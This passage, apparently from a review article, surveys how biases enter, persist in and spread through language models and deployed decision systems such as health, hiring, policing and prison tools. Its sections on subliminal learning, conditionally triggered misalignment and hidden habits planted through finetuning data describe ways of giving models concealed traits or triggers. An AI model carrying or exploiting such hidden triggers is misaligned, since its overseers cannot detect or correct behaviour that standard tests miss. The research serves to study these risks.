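The experiment may also understate the effect of finetuning. To save money, the researchers used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The developers' fully finetuned T5 had a belief bias of 0.50, compared with 0.10 for the LoRA version. Six fully finetuned models that other groups had built on Llama 2 and Mistral provided a partial check. Grouping them by pretrained model separated them better than grouping them by finetuning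 data, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014.

The swap also cannot show which part of pretraining matters. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and pretraining text, and swapping the finetuning data changed none of these.

### How finetuning can strengthen a bias

Two years earlier, members of the same group compared pretrained models with their finetuned versions in *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023). They found that finetuning often introduced cognitive biases or made them stronger, which seems to contradict the group's later conclusion.

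One of their tests measured the certainty effect. In the first of two questions, the model chooses between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. In the second, both chances are four times as large, so the choice is between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Expected utility theory requires the same choice both times, but many people switch to the $3,000 when it becomes certain. The score is the increase in the share of answers choosing the $3,000 from the first question to the second. The table also gives scores for belief bias with valid and invalid arguments.

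| Model | Finetuning | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid | Belief bias, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral | None | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
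| Mistral-Instruct | Instructions | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The jump in the certainty effect between DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003 fits Bini and colleagues' conjecture that human feedback makes a model's preferences more human. Results were mixed for a third bias, the decoy effect, in which adding an obviously inferior product makes people favour the product it most resembles. Flan-T5 showed this effect when the decoy resembled the cheaper option (a score of 0.20), but showed the reverse when the decoy resembled the expensive one (−0.18).

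The two sets of findings are compatible because the 2023 tests compared a model before and after finetuning, while researchers used the swap to find out why finetuned models differ from one another. For example, on belief bias with valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 before finetuning, so neither had much of the bias. After their developers finetuned them, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Finetuning produced both large scores, but the swap showed that the direction depended on which pretrained model the researchers started with.

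Itzhak and colleagues explain this by supposing that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which finetuning then brings out. They did not measure the latent bias directly, and the pretrained models' low scores may partly reflect trouble answering questions at all. Yahia and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which may be why they detected social biases long before finetuning.

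### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Finetuning data can also carry a trait that nobody would find by reading them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
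2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They finetune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without telling it about cats.
4. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

Some student models name cats far more often after training than before. One answered, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that some students mention the teacher's favourite animal even when answering everyday questions. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that process images as well as text.

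Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student must have the same starting weights, the numbers that set the strength of a network's connections. In practice, both are copies of one base model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes a proposed explanation based on the few points in a list where a teacher with a different preference would have picked a different number. Learning to copy those picks may move the student's weights in the same direction that the preference moved the teacher's. In a network with different starting weights, the same picks would presumably involve different connections, and learning them would not necessarily transfer the preference.

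The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest with a medium-sized LoRA addition and vanished when they finetuned the whole network. It usually required the same system prompt in training and testing. In one experiment, the untrained model mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers. The researchers then finetuned it on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. Under that prompt, it mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers. Under a prompt that identified it as Qwen, its real name, it mentioned them in 1 percent. Nief and colleagues also found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

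Most of the traits in these experiments were simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, tree or band. The experiments show that removing biased sentences from a model's output may not make that output safe to train on, but they don't show that anchoring or ethnic prejudice spreads this way.

### What later training leaves behind

In the models that Yahia and colleagues tracked, overall social bias stayed about level through the stages of training after pretraining, including finetuning on instructions, on people's preferences and on answers that a computer can check. Only some types of bias shifted, and only slightly.

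The researchers also asked whether finetuning had changed the way the network produces a stereotype. They first measured how strongly a model preferred the stereotyped sentence. Next they added random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", which weakened the preference. Finally they restored the original signal at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference came back:

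share recovered = (preference after restoring − preference with noise) / (original preference − preference with noise)

If noise lowers the preference from 0.10 to 0.02 and restoring the signal at one point raises it to 0.08, that point has recovered 75 percent of the loss. The same points mattered before and after finetuning. The researchers then inserted the finetuned model's signal into the pretrained model, and vice versa. In both models, the swapped signal restored the preference about as well as the model's own signal did, so finetuning seems to have left the underlying mechanism in place.

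The strength of the preference did change, but not consistently. Stereotypes about professions became 14 percent stronger in OLMo 2 and 10 percent stronger in Qwen2.5, but 9 percent weaker in Llama 3.2. Stereotypes about race became slightly weaker in all three.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. They found that social bias does not decay much in standard later training. They did not test finetuning aimed at the bias, so they cannot say whether deliberate removal would fail.

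Some evidence suggests that the effects of changes to pretraining last. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers gave some models extra pretraining text that portrayed AI behavior positively, then put every model through identical later training. The models with the extra text gave misaligned answers (ones that conflict with their developers' intentions) 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for models with ordinary text. But models with extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up better aligned than the ordinary ones, so adding examples of a fault does not always strengthen it in the finished model. Misalignment is also not a human bias, and stereotypes may respond differently.

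### Removing a bias on purpose

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tried to remove gender bias after pretraining and then checked whether the improvement survived more finetuning. They asked models questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers, and measured bias as the gap between the two answers' shares of their combined probability. If a model gives "women" a probability of 6 percent and "men" 2 percent, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the gap is 0.5. A model without this bias would have a gap of zero.

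The training lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer and raises the probability of the other answer. This alone could overshoot and reverse the bias, so the training also penalises any difference between the two probabilities. Another penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral prompts.

This reduced gender bias in versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi. The researchers then used the models to make predictions about matters such as credit and employment from personal records, in some cases after finetuning them for the task. In most settings, the predictions treated men and women more equally than those of the untreated models, with no significant loss of accuracy. The researchers chose the final version of each model by accuracy alone, so the improvement did not come from picking the fairest version. Their result counts against the view that only pretraining can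 fix a bias, at least for gender and for one further round of finetuning. They did not test whether the bias returns after repeated retraining.

Other attempts at removal have had less clear results. One method is to finetune a model on balanced text, for example text in which the genders have been swapped. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) compared this with finetuning on the same text before balancing. Much of the apparent reduction in bias on standard tests also appeared with the unbalanced text, so finetuning itself seems to have caused it. Balancing did help on one new test, in which models completed sentences about gender stereotypes.

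Removing one bias can also worsen another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four methods for reducing bias to ten models and measured bias about gender, profession, religion and race. In many cases, reducing one of these biases increased another. A test that covers only the bias a developer set out to fix would miss this.

Finetuning can reduce a bias in one kind of test but not in another. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) looked at how models judge speakers of different dialects. After finetuning against this bias, models generally showed less of it when they rated one speaker at a time. When they compared two speakers, finetuning reduced the bias for traits such as determination and rudeness but increased it for others, including intelligence and laziness. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants would be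 asking it for this kind of comparison.

Research on other unwanted traits points to the same danger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that three common remedies could make harmful behaviour disappear from standard tests, but it could return when something in the prompt triggered it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that finetuning examples with little effect on their own can give a model a hidden habit when researchers add clean, contrasting examples.

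These training experiments mostly use models much smaller than the leading ones, because pretraining is expensive and few companies release their checkpoints. Yahia and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the models in the swap had 7 and 11 billion. Larger models may behave differently. For example, Patel and colleagues found that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters made more assumptions about gender than one with 160 million.

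### Steering a model away from a bias

Another approach adjusts a model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes text, without changing the trained network itself. If a bias corresponds to a particular direction in these numbers, subtracting that direction might weaken the bias. *CogBias* tested this on two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

To find the direction, the researchers gave the model pairs of prompts that posed the same question but offered opposite advice. For the habit of picking the first option in a list, one prompt suggested that options listed first might deserve more attention, and the other warned that order is no guide to quality. The direction v is the average difference between the activations:

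v = average activations with the biasing advice − average activations with the warning

new activations = old activations − α × v

Here α sets the strength of the correction. In an earlier version of the experiment, only one prompt in each pair contained a warning. A simple classifier could tell the two sets of activations apart more than 99 percent of the time, but it was detecting the warning rather than the bias.

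The researchers measured how often the models gave biased answers in four families of bias, and checked their general ability on 25 other tests. The table shows the drop in the share of biased answers, averaged over the two models, and the last column shows the change in Qwen's general ability.

| Family | Example | Drop in biased answers | Cost to Qwen, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Anchoring on a number | 27.9% | −19.0 |
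| Information processing | Preferring a product because of the order | 28.4% | −10.8 |
| Social | Filling a gap in a story with a stereotype | 29.7% | −0.3 |
| Response | Picking the first option in a list | 26.0% | −1.1 |

Llama lost less than one point on average. Qwen's large losses came with the two families that needed the strongest correction the researchers tried. The percentage drops are relative to a starting score of 0.5, so a 28 percent reduction still leaves a score of about 0.36. Each drop is also the best result from 93 combinations of strength and layer for that model and family, with 100 questions per family. Choosing the best of so many combinations can exaggerate an effect.

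Subtracting random directions also reduced the biases, and the directions the researchers had found did only 1.6 percent better. A direction found for one family worked almost as well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the network generally, which would also help explain why Qwen got worse at other tasks. Even where steering works, it has to stay on, because it does not change the weights that produce the bias.

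## Records of deployed decision systems

Training experiments can show where a bias enters a model, but most use models that nobody relies on. Hospitals, employers, police forces and prisons have used automated systems to make decisions about people for years. Biased data explain only part of what has gone wrong. Designers also choose what a system predicts, which examples it learns from and how its output affects the next round of data.

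### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Many US health systems give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to identify the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. The study used records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, including the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health.

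Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of cost understated how ill Black patients were.

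Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons for the difference in spending. Poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work, some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. Prejudice may therefore have contributed, but the algorithm would have had the same bias if the whole difference had come from transport and working hours. Its developers could also have chosen cost as the target without having any opinion about race. Insurance records already contained the costs, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The choice was also standard in the industry. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs.

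To estimate how many Black patients were missing out, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a working algorithm would have to predict, so the researchers also trained three new algorithms that differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict.

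| What the algorithm predicts | Black share of the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs almost doubled the share of Black patients. It made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones.

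The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with a given score by 84 percent. The bias shrank because people deliberately corrected it, rather than fading on its own. The paper describes the correction as a plan for a future version, not a change hospitals had made.

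Human review had corrected little of the bias. Doctors could consider enrolling any patient with a score above the 55th percentile, and 19.2 percent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, while picking those predicted to have the most illness would have made it 26.9 percent.

### Hiring systems and past decisions

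An employer can automate hiring by training a program on its past decisions. If its managers used to pass over qualified women, a program that accurately predicts their choices will do the same. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites the hiring tools of Amazon and other companies in 2018 as examples. It argues that such tools can make the bias worse because the people they select become examples for the next round of training.

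Employers can now ask a general language model to screen applicants without training it on their own decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They followed the design of an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants with distinctively White names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

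Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for the name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to each candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted just the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and just the Black-named candidate in 443. Across all 24,024 pairs, the gap was:

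(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

This gap was a little larger than the one among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no reliable difference. Two of the nine results could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku.

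The human bias appeared in the 2023 model and reversed in most of the later ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias and then moved models towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, since GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 points and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable gap. But GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, still favoured Black names by 1.6 points. The researchers didn't test what caused the changes, and a single model is weak evidence about models from 2023.

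The audit compares separate products in a simulated task, so it cannot show whether a bias fades within one employer's system. The models gave one-word answers to a fixed prompt, and the researchers turned off reasoning in the models that had it. An employer might instead ask for a ranking, add its own instructions or have a person check the results.

The wording of the job advertisement can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models that anyone can download, and stated each candidate's race instead of hinting at it with a name. Models could favour non-White candidates over White ones when advertisements used inclusive language, but could put non-White candidates at a disadvantage when advertisements used coded language about cultural fit. An audit that used only one type of advertisement might find one bias and miss the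 other.

Gao and colleagues cite research on credit markets in which machine learning predicted more accurately but widened disparities between racial groups, because some groups gained more than others from the better predictions.

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated.

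### Police records that depend on patrols

Predictive-policing programs use records of past crimes to decide where to send patrols. Officers then record the crimes they find, and those records feed into the next prediction. As a result, the program gets little information about places that officers rarely visit. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop mathematically.

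Suppose two districts have equal crime, so that a patrol in either has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime. District A happens to start with 6 recorded crimes and district B with 4. Each round, the police divide 100 patrols in proportion to the records. In the first round, 60 patrols go to A and find 6 crimes on average, while 40 go to B and find 4. The table continues this example and shows the effect of the correction that Ensign and colleagues propose.

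| After round | Records in A and B | A's share of patrols | Records with correction | A's share with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 and 4 | 60% | 6 and 4 | 60% |
| 1 | 12 and 8 | 60% | 8.4 and 6.4 | 57% |
| 2 | 18 and 12 | 60% | 10.9 and 8.9 | 55% |
| 3 | 24 and 16 | 60% | 13.3 and 11.3 | 54% |
| 10 | 66 and 44 | 60% | 30.8 and 28.8 | 52% |

Without the correction, the gap in recorded crime grows from 2 to 22 in ten rounds, although the districts are equally safe. The program keeps sending A the same share of patrols, so it never corrects its mistake, and the growing number of records makes that allocation seem justified.

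These figures are averages. In the model, the police choose one district at a time at random, with chances in proportion to the records, so early luck can change the share. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem about drawing coloured balls from an urn to show where it ends up:

A's long-run share ~ Beta(6, 4)

The final share is therefore random, with a spread that depends only on the starting records. It averages 60 percent, but A has about a one in six chance of ending up with more than three-quarters of the patrols and a one in four chance of ending up with less than half. A small initial difference can grow, but when crime is equal it does not grow on average.

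A runaway becomes certain when the crime rates differ even slightly. If patrols find crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent in B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B, but this can take a very long time. With 10 records in each district at the start, the average growth rates imply that B will receive two-thirds of the patrols only after about 30,000 recorded crimes. The share changes faster when the crime rates are further apart.

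Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations using police records from Oakland, California, and estimates of drug use there. One district had 609 past records and another had 7, but their estimated daily drug offences were 3.69 and 2.36. Allocating patrols in proportion to estimated offences would have sent 61 percent of them to the first district. The simulation sent almost all patrols there at the start and all of them by the end. Adding crimes reported by residents weakened this effect but did not remove it. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program used in Los Angeles and other cities. Its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level.

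The proposed correction discards a larger share of records from more heavily patrolled places. If 60 percent of patrols go to A, the program ignores each new record from A with 60 percent probability and each new record from B with 40 percent probability. In the first round of the example, it keeps an average of 2.4 new records from each district, which reflects their equal crime. In the simulations, this brought the predictions close to the estimated crime rates without changing PredPol itself.

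Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may fail if the records don't reflect the true rates of crime, and there is considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. The correction adjusts for where officers go, but not for the share of offences they record there. If A and B had the same amount of crime but officers in A recorded twice as large a share of the offences they saw, the corrected program would learn that A had twice as much crime.

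The model also covers only two districts, ignores differences between crimes and assumes that patrols do not deter crime. If they did, sending more patrols to A might reduce the number of offences they found and weaken the loop. The evidence comes from equations and simulations, so it shows what such a program could do rather than where a police force actually sent its officers.

### Habits and deadlines

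Using cost as a stand-in for health was an industry habit, and interviews can help explain why such habits last. For the dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who build, manage or oversee AI systems. They described having to justify work on fairness in workplaces that prioritized deadlines, budgets and performance targets. They said that good intentions at the start of a project weakened as development sped up and policies remained vague, and that companies applied their own fairness rules unevenly. Many wanted outside regulation to set a common standard.

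Interviews like these can reveal pressures that don't appear in a system's data. A developer might know that a target is poor but keep it because a better one would delay the launch. But nine people are too few to show how common such pressures are, and their accounts don't establish that a deadline caused any particular bias. The interviewees may also find it easier to blame a deadline than their own judgement.

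People are also unlikely to report biases they haven't noticed in themselves. Malone-Gawu suggests that confirmation bias may lead developers to favour models that fit their assumptions. Testing that would require an experiment, such as giving developers the same test results for a model they expect to work and one they expect to fail.

### Whether the bias changes over time

Few working systems seem to have been audited repeatedly over several years. One exception is PATTERN, which US federal prisons use to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Prisoners it rates as lower-risk can earn extra credit towards early release. A 2018 law requires a yearly review, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons lists only four, published between January 2021 and August 2024.

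The latest of these, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), followed about 40,000 people for three years after their release. Among people with the same risk score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than White men to return to prison or face a new arrest, so the tool overestimated their risk. The review found that this gap had "continued to worsen". The gap for Black women had grown from 6.9 to 7.9 points since the previous review, while the gap for Hispanic men had shrunk from about 6 to just over 4.

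The tool also erred in the opposite direction, underestimating the risk for Native American men by 12.5 points and the risk of a violent offence for Black men by about 5 points. An earlier summary from the National Institute of Justice reported errors in the same directions.

The last two reviews tested the same version of the scoring formula, so revisions to the formula can't explain why the gaps changed. The people leaving prison differed from year to year, and police may have changed whom they arrested. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, so part of each gap may reflect policing rather than behaviour.

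Even this series cannot show how staff and prisoners responded to PATTERN scores, or how early release affected reoffending. Everyone in the four reviews left prison before the tool came into use in January 2020, and researchers calculated their scores afterwards.

A single audit can't show whether a bias fades because it measures the bias only once. Even two audits can be hard to compare. Suppose a hospital's algorithm underestimates Black patients' needs by 6 percent one year and 4 percent two years later. The developer may have updated the model, doctors may have changed which treatments they record, or the hospital may have begun to serve different patients. The scores may also have become less biased while doctors became less likely to correct the remaining errors.

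Researchers can separate some of these causes by running an old model alongside its updated version. Davis, Dorn and colleagues did this in *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) with three models they built to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery. They trained the models on operations from 2013 at US veterans' hospitals, then tested them every three months on operations from the following ten years, almost 1.6 million in total. Doctors never used these models, so the results don't capture any changes in how people respond to predictions.

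All three original models were more accurate for women than for men at the start, and this gap widened over time. Updating the models returned the gap almost to its starting level in the readmission model, reduced it in the mortality model and made no difference in the pneumonia model. The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for White patients, and updating did not close the resulting gap.

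By another measure, the pneumonia model became fairer. Davis and colleagues checked how closely its predicted risks matched the actual rates of pneumonia, and found that the gap between men and women narrowed over the ten years because the predictions for men got worse while those for women stayed about the same. When they updated the model, the predictions improved more for men, who made up 91 percent of the cases, and much of the gap returned.

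## Biases passed back and forth between people and models

Doctors never used the surgery models that Davis and colleagues tested, so those models could not affect later patients' records. Most systems in use do affect the data that later models learn from, and models also learn directly from text that other models wrote. A bias can grow or shrink each time it passes through this cycle.

### A chain of learners

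The simplest loop is a chain in which each learner gets its data from the one before, a process called iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied such chains to explain how languages change. In their model, each person learns a language from the previous person's sentences, then produces the sentences that the next person learns from.

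Take the earlier learner whose prior had the weight of 8 imaginary heads and 2 imaginary tails, and suppose that every learner in a chain starts with that prior. The first one sees 10 tosses of a fair coin. It then makes up 10 tosses, using its own estimate as the chance of heads, and the second learner sees only those. From then on, the expected estimates follow this rule:

new estimate = (8 + 10 × previous learner's estimate) / 20

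The first three learners' expected estimates are 0.65, 0.725 and 0.76, and later ones approach 0.80, the value that every learner started with. Each learner applies Bayes' rule correctly to the tosses it sees, but each one adds the imaginary 8 heads and 2 tails again, while the real tosses entered the chain only once.

Giving each learner more tosses slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. The distance to 0.80 halves at every step with 10 tosses each, but shrinks by only about 9 percent per step with 100.

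Griffiths and Kalish proved a general version of this result. They assumed that each learner picks a hypothesis at random, according to the probabilities it has after seeing the data. As the chain gets longer, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability. The chain must also be able to get from any hypothesis to any other. If learners always copied two languages perfectly, the chain would stay with the language it started with. The result can also change if each learner hears several speakers, or if the world limits what people talk about.

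A chain can even exaggerate the prior if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis. Suppose they consider only two coins, one that lands heads 60 percent of the time and one that lands heads 40 percent of the time, and initially give the heads coin a probability of 0.6. Each learner sees two tosses, so it chooses the tails coin only after two tails. If the previous learner chose the tails coin, the next one switches to the heads coin 64 percent of the time. If the previous learner chose the heads coin, the next one switches away 16 percent of the time. Griffiths and Kalish's formula for a chain with two hypotheses then gives:

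long-run share choosing the heads coin = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.8

The prior was 60 percent, but the share has reached 80 percent. With 10 tosses per learner, the share would be 69 percent. If learners picked at random according to their probabilities, the share would end at 60 percent in both cases.

Fresh data from the world can limit the drift, but the effect depends on whether later learners keep that data. The table shows expected estimates for the original chain, in which every learner starts with 8 imaginary heads and 2 imaginary tails, and the first learner sees 10 real tosses.

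| What each later learner sees | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Learner 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tosses made up by the previous learner | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 made-up tosses and 5 new real ones | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 made-up tosses, plus everything earlier learners saw | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10 new real tosses, plus everything earlier learners saw | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

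If half of what each learner sees is real data, the bias stops growing but never disappears, because each learner sees only five real tosses. Keeping the original tosses holds the average across chains at 0.65, although individual chains can drift, as the shares of police patrols did. The prior's influence disappears only when real data keep accumulating.

### Models that learn from model output

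A language model trained on another model's text is in a similar position to a learner in the chain. Repeated training of this kind can make a model's output less varied and less like human writing, a problem called model collapse. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) examines what happens to social bias during this process.

The experiments used a collection of professional biographies labeled with each person's gender and occupation. The researchers had language models generate synthetic biographies, continued the models' pretraining on them, and repeated the process. They tried four versions, varying how they prompted the models and built up the training data. In all four, the models' association of occupations with gender grew stronger before the usual signs of collapse appeared. A developer who watched only for those signs could miss the growing bias.

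These experiments deliberately and repeatedly exposed the models to synthetic text. The coin example suggests that keeping human biographies in every round would slow the change, but it can't show how many biographies a language model would need.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that a similar process is already making commercial models more biased. They say biased output shapes people's decisions, and the results of those decisions enter the training data for the next model. Each step is plausible, but comparing successive commercial models can't isolate the loop's effect, because the models differ in many other ways. Gao and colleagues' hiring audit found the human preference for White names in a 2023 model, but the preference had reversed in most of the later ones.

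### From people to a model and back

Experimenters can isolate part of the loop by training a model on people's answers and then showing its answers to new people. Glickman and Sharot (2024) did this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using a task with a correct answer. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. That rate fell from 57 percent in the first block of trials to 52 percent in the rest.

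The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on the 5,000 answers. It answered "sad" for 65 percent of new sets, amplifying the bias from 3 percentage points to 15. To find out why, they trained the same network on other sets of labels.

| Labels used for training | Labels that were correct | Excess of "sad" labels | Excess of "sad" answers from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
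| Correct labels with 3 percent switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels, slightly more often "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The network amplified the bias only when the labels were noisy. With random labels, the faces contained no information about the right answer, so the best strategy was to give the more common label every time. This strategy was right 53 percent of the time, and any mixture of answers would do worse. The coin learners who always chose the most probable hypothesis exaggerated their prior in the same way.

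Next, 50 new people judged 300 sets of faces. After each judgement they saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer 33 percent of the time. Their initial judgements, made before they saw the network's answer, also shifted, from 51 percent "sad" in the first block to 61 percent in the last.

For comparison, Glickman and Sharot also ran the experiment with people in place of the network. A second group studied 100 answers from the original participants, then judged new faces on their own. They answered "sad" 55 percent of the time, not reliably different from the original 53 percent. Seeing the second group's answers had no measurable effect on a third group.

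To test whether the difference came from the answers themselves or from what people believed about their source, the researchers repeated the experiment with false labels. They told some participants that the network's answers came from a person, and others that human answers came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What people were told | "Sad" judgements, first to last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
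|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 51% to 61% | 33% |
| Network | Person | 51% to 55% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49% to 55% | 32% |
| People | Person | No reliable change | 11% |

Both the source of the answers and their label affected how biased people became. People picked up some of the network's bias even when they thought it was a person. They also became more biased after seeing human answers they believed came from an AI, but the same kind of answers had no measurable effect when labelled as human.

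Another experiment used an algorithm with a much larger error. People estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. One algorithm was always correct, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one made scattered errors of the same average size. After 30 trials with each, people overestimated by 2.7 points with the biased algorithm, up from 0.6 points before they saw any algorithm. The scattered errors produced no reliable bias. The accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so the same kind of learning can correct errors.

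The accurate and biased algorithms changed people's judgements by about the same amount, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85 percent of the pictures showed White men. Participants looked at six faces and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32 percent of the time before seeing the program's pictures and 38 percent of the time afterwards. A separate group that saw abstract patterns instead of the pictures showed no increase. The task has no agreed right answer, and participants chose again soon after seeing the pictures, so the result does not show a lasting change in their beliefs.

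### After the system is gone

A bias is more serious if people keep it after they stop using the system. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used an imaginary disease to test whether this happens. Participants saw images of tissue with dark and light cells and had to diagnose the patient by which colour was more common. Some had help from a fictitious AI, which was right on 50 of 60 images and wrong on the ten that had 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones.

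In the first experiment, students who had this help made 2.2 errors on those ten images, compared with 0.7 for students who worked alone. In two more experiments, the researchers switched the AI off and asked people to continue without it.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) repeated the procedure and also tested a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows error rates on the type of image the AI always got wrong.

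| Experiment | With the AI | After it was switched off | People who had not used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 people | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, 198 people, no warning | 30% | 28% | Not tested |
| 2026, 198 people, warning | 17% | 14% | Not tested |
| 2026, 243 people, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, 243 people, warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

People kept making the AI's error after the AI was removed, though usually less often. They did so even though the correct answer was visible in the image and most of them said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. Practicing without the AI first didn't prevent the error either. In the experiment with 197 people, half began without the AI and made errors on 7 percent of these images. When they started receiving its advice, their error rate rose to 37 percent.

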